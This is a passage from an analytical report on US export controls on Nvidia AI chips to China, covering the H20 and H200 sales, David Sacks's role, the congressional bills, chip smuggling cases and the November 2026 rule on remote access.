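That combination makes the H20 much more useful for running models than for training them. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. In another invented example, a model uses 40 billion one-byte numbers for each token. The H20 needs 10 milliseconds to read them but only about 0.3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The H200 reads them in 8.3 milliseconds, so it is only 20% faster despite its far greater processing speed.

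Operators can reduce the waiting by serving many users each time the chip reads the model. On these numbers, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 200 on the H200. Long conversations make bandwidth matter more again, because the chip must also read each user's stored text separately. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model, so arithmetic limits its speed and the H20 is far slower than the H200.

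The H20 can still contribute to training. Patel and colleagues point out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, which is the same work as running a finished model. Sacks had made much the same point in April 2025, when he defended the ban.

On these figures, "lagging" describes the H20's processing speed reasonably well. Both Ascends are faster, although neither has more bandwidth. The H200 beats both on speed and bandwidth, and Nvidia can make it in quantities Huawei cannot match. It would also help China most in training, where Huawei is weakest. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish.

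### A fixed limit or a rising one

Rhodium Group describes two ways to limit the performance of chips sold to China. The Biden administration used the one Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place", which sets a fixed limit so that China's disadvantage grows each year as American chips improve. Under the other, a "sliding scale", Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improve.

The case for a sliding scale rests on an old principle of export control, that banning a product achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. Once Huawei can match a fixed limit, the ban no longer keeps that level of performance out of China and only shuts Nvidia out of the market. The argument is weaker if Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, which may be true even if its chips are as good. Patel and colleagues therefore proposed raising the limit only when China could ship a competitive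 chip "in significant volumes".

A sliding scale also rewards Beijing for supporting Huawei. As Rhodium Group noted, each improvement in Chinese chips would pressure Washington to allow exports of better American ones, so the same investment would give China better chips from both countries.

Sacks's rule allows more than a limit tied to Huawei would, because its limit rises with Nvidia's products, which are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times by 2027. It does not expect Huawei's Ascend chips to come close to the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, until late 2028. Blackwell will lag Nvidia's newest product well before then, so Sacks's rule would allow its sale to China, while a limit tied to Huawei would block sales until Huawei had a similar chip to sell.

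### The hawks' case and the military objection

Export-control hawks argue that Chinese AI companies' biggest shortage is compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and that America's lasting advantage would be the number and quality of its chips. More chips let a country run more experiments and serve more users, even if its best model is no better. Patel and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek, which served its R1 model slowly to save compute.

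Hawks worry most about large sales of the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that three million H200s have more than three times the processing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Three million H20s would have about half as much processing power as Huawei's output. Nvidia actually delivered far fewer H200s, largely because Beijing held them back, so the calculation describes only what Sacks's policy permitted in principle.

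Hawks also object that China's military may use the chips. When BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, it said that China used such computing to develop weapons and to speed up military planning. The same chip can run a customer-service model or analyse drone images, and a seller has little means of checking which. The H20's strength in running finished models doesn't reduce this risk, because an army would mostly run models rather than train them.

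Huang replied in July 2025 that China's military would not rely on American chips because the US government could cut off the supply. That is plausible for weapons, but less so for research or planning, where having to switch chips later would do less harm. A better reply is that the military probably needs only a small part of China's compute and could take it from Huawei's production first. American sales would then help the military mainly by leaving more compute for companies whose models it could later use.

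Supporters of the H20 sales can answer both objections by pointing out, as Sacks did in October 2025, that Biden's rules had also allowed the chip. But the Biden administration set its limit in 2023, before reasoning models greatly increased the computing power needed to run a model, and Rhodium Group noted that some observers took DeepSeek's success as a reason to extend the controls to chips like the H20. The reply also doesn't apply to the H200, which Biden's rules had kept out of China.

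## How US policy moved, and what Congress did

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration went from barring sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to licensing sales of the much faster H200. Sacks publicly argued for looser controls, as did Nvidia, which had the most to gain. The chips were also useful to Trump in trade talks with China.

### From the H20 ban to the revenue share

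On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sacks made the same complaint about bandwidth on the All-In podcast a few days later, but he was explaining a decision the government had already made.

His influence is easier to see in BIS's announcement on 13 May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January, and it would have set up a worldwide tiered system of chip licences. Sacks had attacked the rule, and he was in the Gulf that week promoting the deals meant to replace it. The chip industry and allied governments had protested too, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the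 law firm Morrison Foerster. The decision did not change the controls on China.

When the government promised licences for the H20 in July, Sacks cited Huawei as a reason. Lutnick said the chip was part of a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed. If Lutnick was right, the government might have allowed the sales whatever Sacks thought about Huawei. Huang had also lobbied Trump in person days before the promise.

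On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. Sacks had no part in the negotiation as Trump described it, though he later cited the surcharge as proof that Trump was tougher than Biden.

Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law under which BIS works, bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The policy objection was that a payment to the Treasury does not make a sale that endangers national security any safer. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation to put the deal into effect.

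### The weakened Blackwell and the H200

Trump also said on 11 August that he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Sacks's rule did not clearly allow or forbid this. He opposed selling the latest chips, but the middle option he described in October could have covered a weakened Blackwell.

Trump said he would raise the subject with Xi Jinping at their 30 October meeting in South Korea, but said afterwards that he had not. In early November he ruled out the sales. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had advised him against them.

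On 8 December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China as well, provided that the government approved each customer and took a 25% cut. He did not allow sales of Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. He said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. A Reuters report on the news site Ya Libnan (2026) connected the decision to the summit with Xi and to months of lobbying by Huang, while Built In credited both Huang and Sacks. The outcome is close to what Sacks argued for, but also to what Nvidia wanted once it could not sell Blackwell to China, so it is hard to tell how much his advice influenced the decision.

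BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. It had previously reviewed applications for chips like the H200 with a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant showed a strong reason to approve. The new rule replaced this with case-by-case review for chips under two limits. The first is on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Biden's main limit was a TPP of 4,800, and the new one is 21,000. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, the H200 about 15,800 and the B300 about 40,000, so the new limit admits the H200 but excludes the B300. The second limit, 6.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, also admits the H200 and excludes the B300.

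The rule therefore set the number that Sacks had declined to give, and that number does not rise automatically when Nvidia releases a new generation of chips. BIS added conditions: an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, the buyer must have procedures to keep out military users, and Nvidia may send China at most half as much of a product as it sells to American customers.

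The testing requirement also brought the chips into the United States. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explained that Nvidia sent them through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Although the chips were only imported to be re-exported, a tariff on imports is easier to defend in court than a charge on exports.

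The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks and his investment firm still held stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI, and that his policies could help those companies. Sacks called the story a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money.

### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties opposed the sales. The leading Republican opponents were John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China; Brian Mast, who chairs House Foreign Affairs; and Senators Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. Prominent Democratic opponents included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi. The Republicans were often arguing with a president of their own party, and the Democrats were often arguing for stricter rules than Biden's.

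Banks and Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The idea appealed to people who had no strong view on China, because chips were scarce and each one exported left one fewer for American companies. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia said the measure would solve a problem that did not exist, White House officials lobbied against it, and press reports named Sacks among its opponents. Congress left it out of the final bill that December.

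The Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to curb smuggling. It would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report any that are diverted. Sacks was in an awkward position to oppose the bill because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he helped write, recommended exploring the same kind of location checks. The bill has not become law.

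Ricketts and Coons proposed a simpler bill, the SAFE Chips Act, on 4 December 2025. For 30 months, it would have barred BIS from licensing any chip better than those China could already buy. Trump approved H200 sales to China four days later, before the bill had advanced.

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act has gone furthest. It would treat sales of advanced chips to China like sales of weapons. The administration would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. The bill's greater effect might be to make proposed sales public, since licence decisions are normally confidential.

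Mast's committee approved the bill by a wide majority in January 2026. Before the vote, Sacks had shared a post on X that called the bill the work of "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff who wanted to weaken Trump's authority. He added, "Correct." That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's sponsorship by Mast, a Republican who generally supports Trump. Sacks's response also did not address whether Congress should have a say.

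In July Banks got the measure into the Senate's defence bill for 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and GAIN AI had failed at that stage the year before.

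### Smuggling and the count of the cabinets

Sacks's policy works only if the United States can keep its newest chips away from China while it sells the older ones. In May 2025, while defending sales to the Gulf, he called the worry about smuggling there "totally fake". He said that AI servers come in huge cabinets and that anyone can visit a data centre and count them.

This is a reasonable point about the Gulf projects, where the chips would be in a few very large sites, most of them run by American companies. It is less convincing elsewhere, because dealers also sell Nvidia's chips in smaller servers, and a chip can go missing before it reaches the data centre where someone would count it. Counting also takes staff, and a month earlier Sacks himself had said that BIS had too few.

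On 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s out of the US, with some of the chips going to China. Prosecutors alleged that others in the scheme, which did not involve the Gulf, had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

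The accusations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company, concern far more chips but are not proved. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Megaspeed spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. US authorities also suspect that it smuggled chips into China. Grunewald recounted that after Singapore detained a Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials who were investigating, and the Justice Department then took over the case. Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

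The Megaspeed case does not disprove what Sacks said, because Singapore is not in the Gulf. The undisputed part of its business, renting servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba, is more of a problem for his reasoning. An inspector could count the server cabinets and find every one in its documented location, even though Alibaba is using the chips.

Grunewald estimated that smuggling and remote access together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute. The estimate combines illegal shipments with rentals that the rules often allowed. If it is even roughly right, the distinction between lagging and leading chips applied to only part of what Chinese developers were using.

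### How many chips BIS approved

Mast published the licence records on 19 November 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD across 21 applications, according to a BIS summary dated 11 May and reported in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

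That is about a quarter of what the companies requested. If all the chips had been H200s, their total compute would have roughly equalled Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

However, the entries for these approvals are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Beijing was holding back most H200s at the border. The figures are therefore a better guide to what Washington was willing to permit than to China's computing power.

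Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, along with two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, so BIS did not necessarily ignore the list. The House committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use what the committee described as possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

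### The tightening of November 2026

On 15 November BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect four days later. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using data centres in third countries. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Sacks had left his White House post nearly eight months before the rule was released.

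The rule requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s at 15,800 TPP each, far fewer than the 113,000 Huawei chips at Horinger. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Morrison Foerster noted that centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

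Sellers now also need a licence to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Sacks had wanted. But it restored the earlier licence requirements he had complained about in May 2025, which cover a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Moolenaar welcomed the change. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

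Nvidia announced its halt to H200 shipments on 17 November, five days after Huang resigned over the affair. The same day, it set up a board committee on national security and export controls, Technopolis News reported. The new rule had not banned the H200, and Nvidia left the chip out of its sales forecast even though it had US approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The company reinstated Huang on 23 November.

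At the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely. According to Hendrix's transcript, Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang sell to China at all. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

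As of early December 2026, Nvidia may still apply to sell the H200 to China, and BIS may still approve sales case by case, but no H200s are being shipped there. Blackwell chips remain barred, and Chinese companies face a new limit on renting either chip abroad.

Sacks has responded to the spying allegations since leaving his post, but his response doesn't help settle the argument about chips. He wrote on X that the leak of a classified memo was so far "the only crime that we know for sure happened", in a post quoted by Raw Story's *MS NOW's Scarborough blows his top on Trump AI advisor* (2026). This was a fair warning against treating the allegations as proved, but the guilty pleas in Texas had already established that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips.
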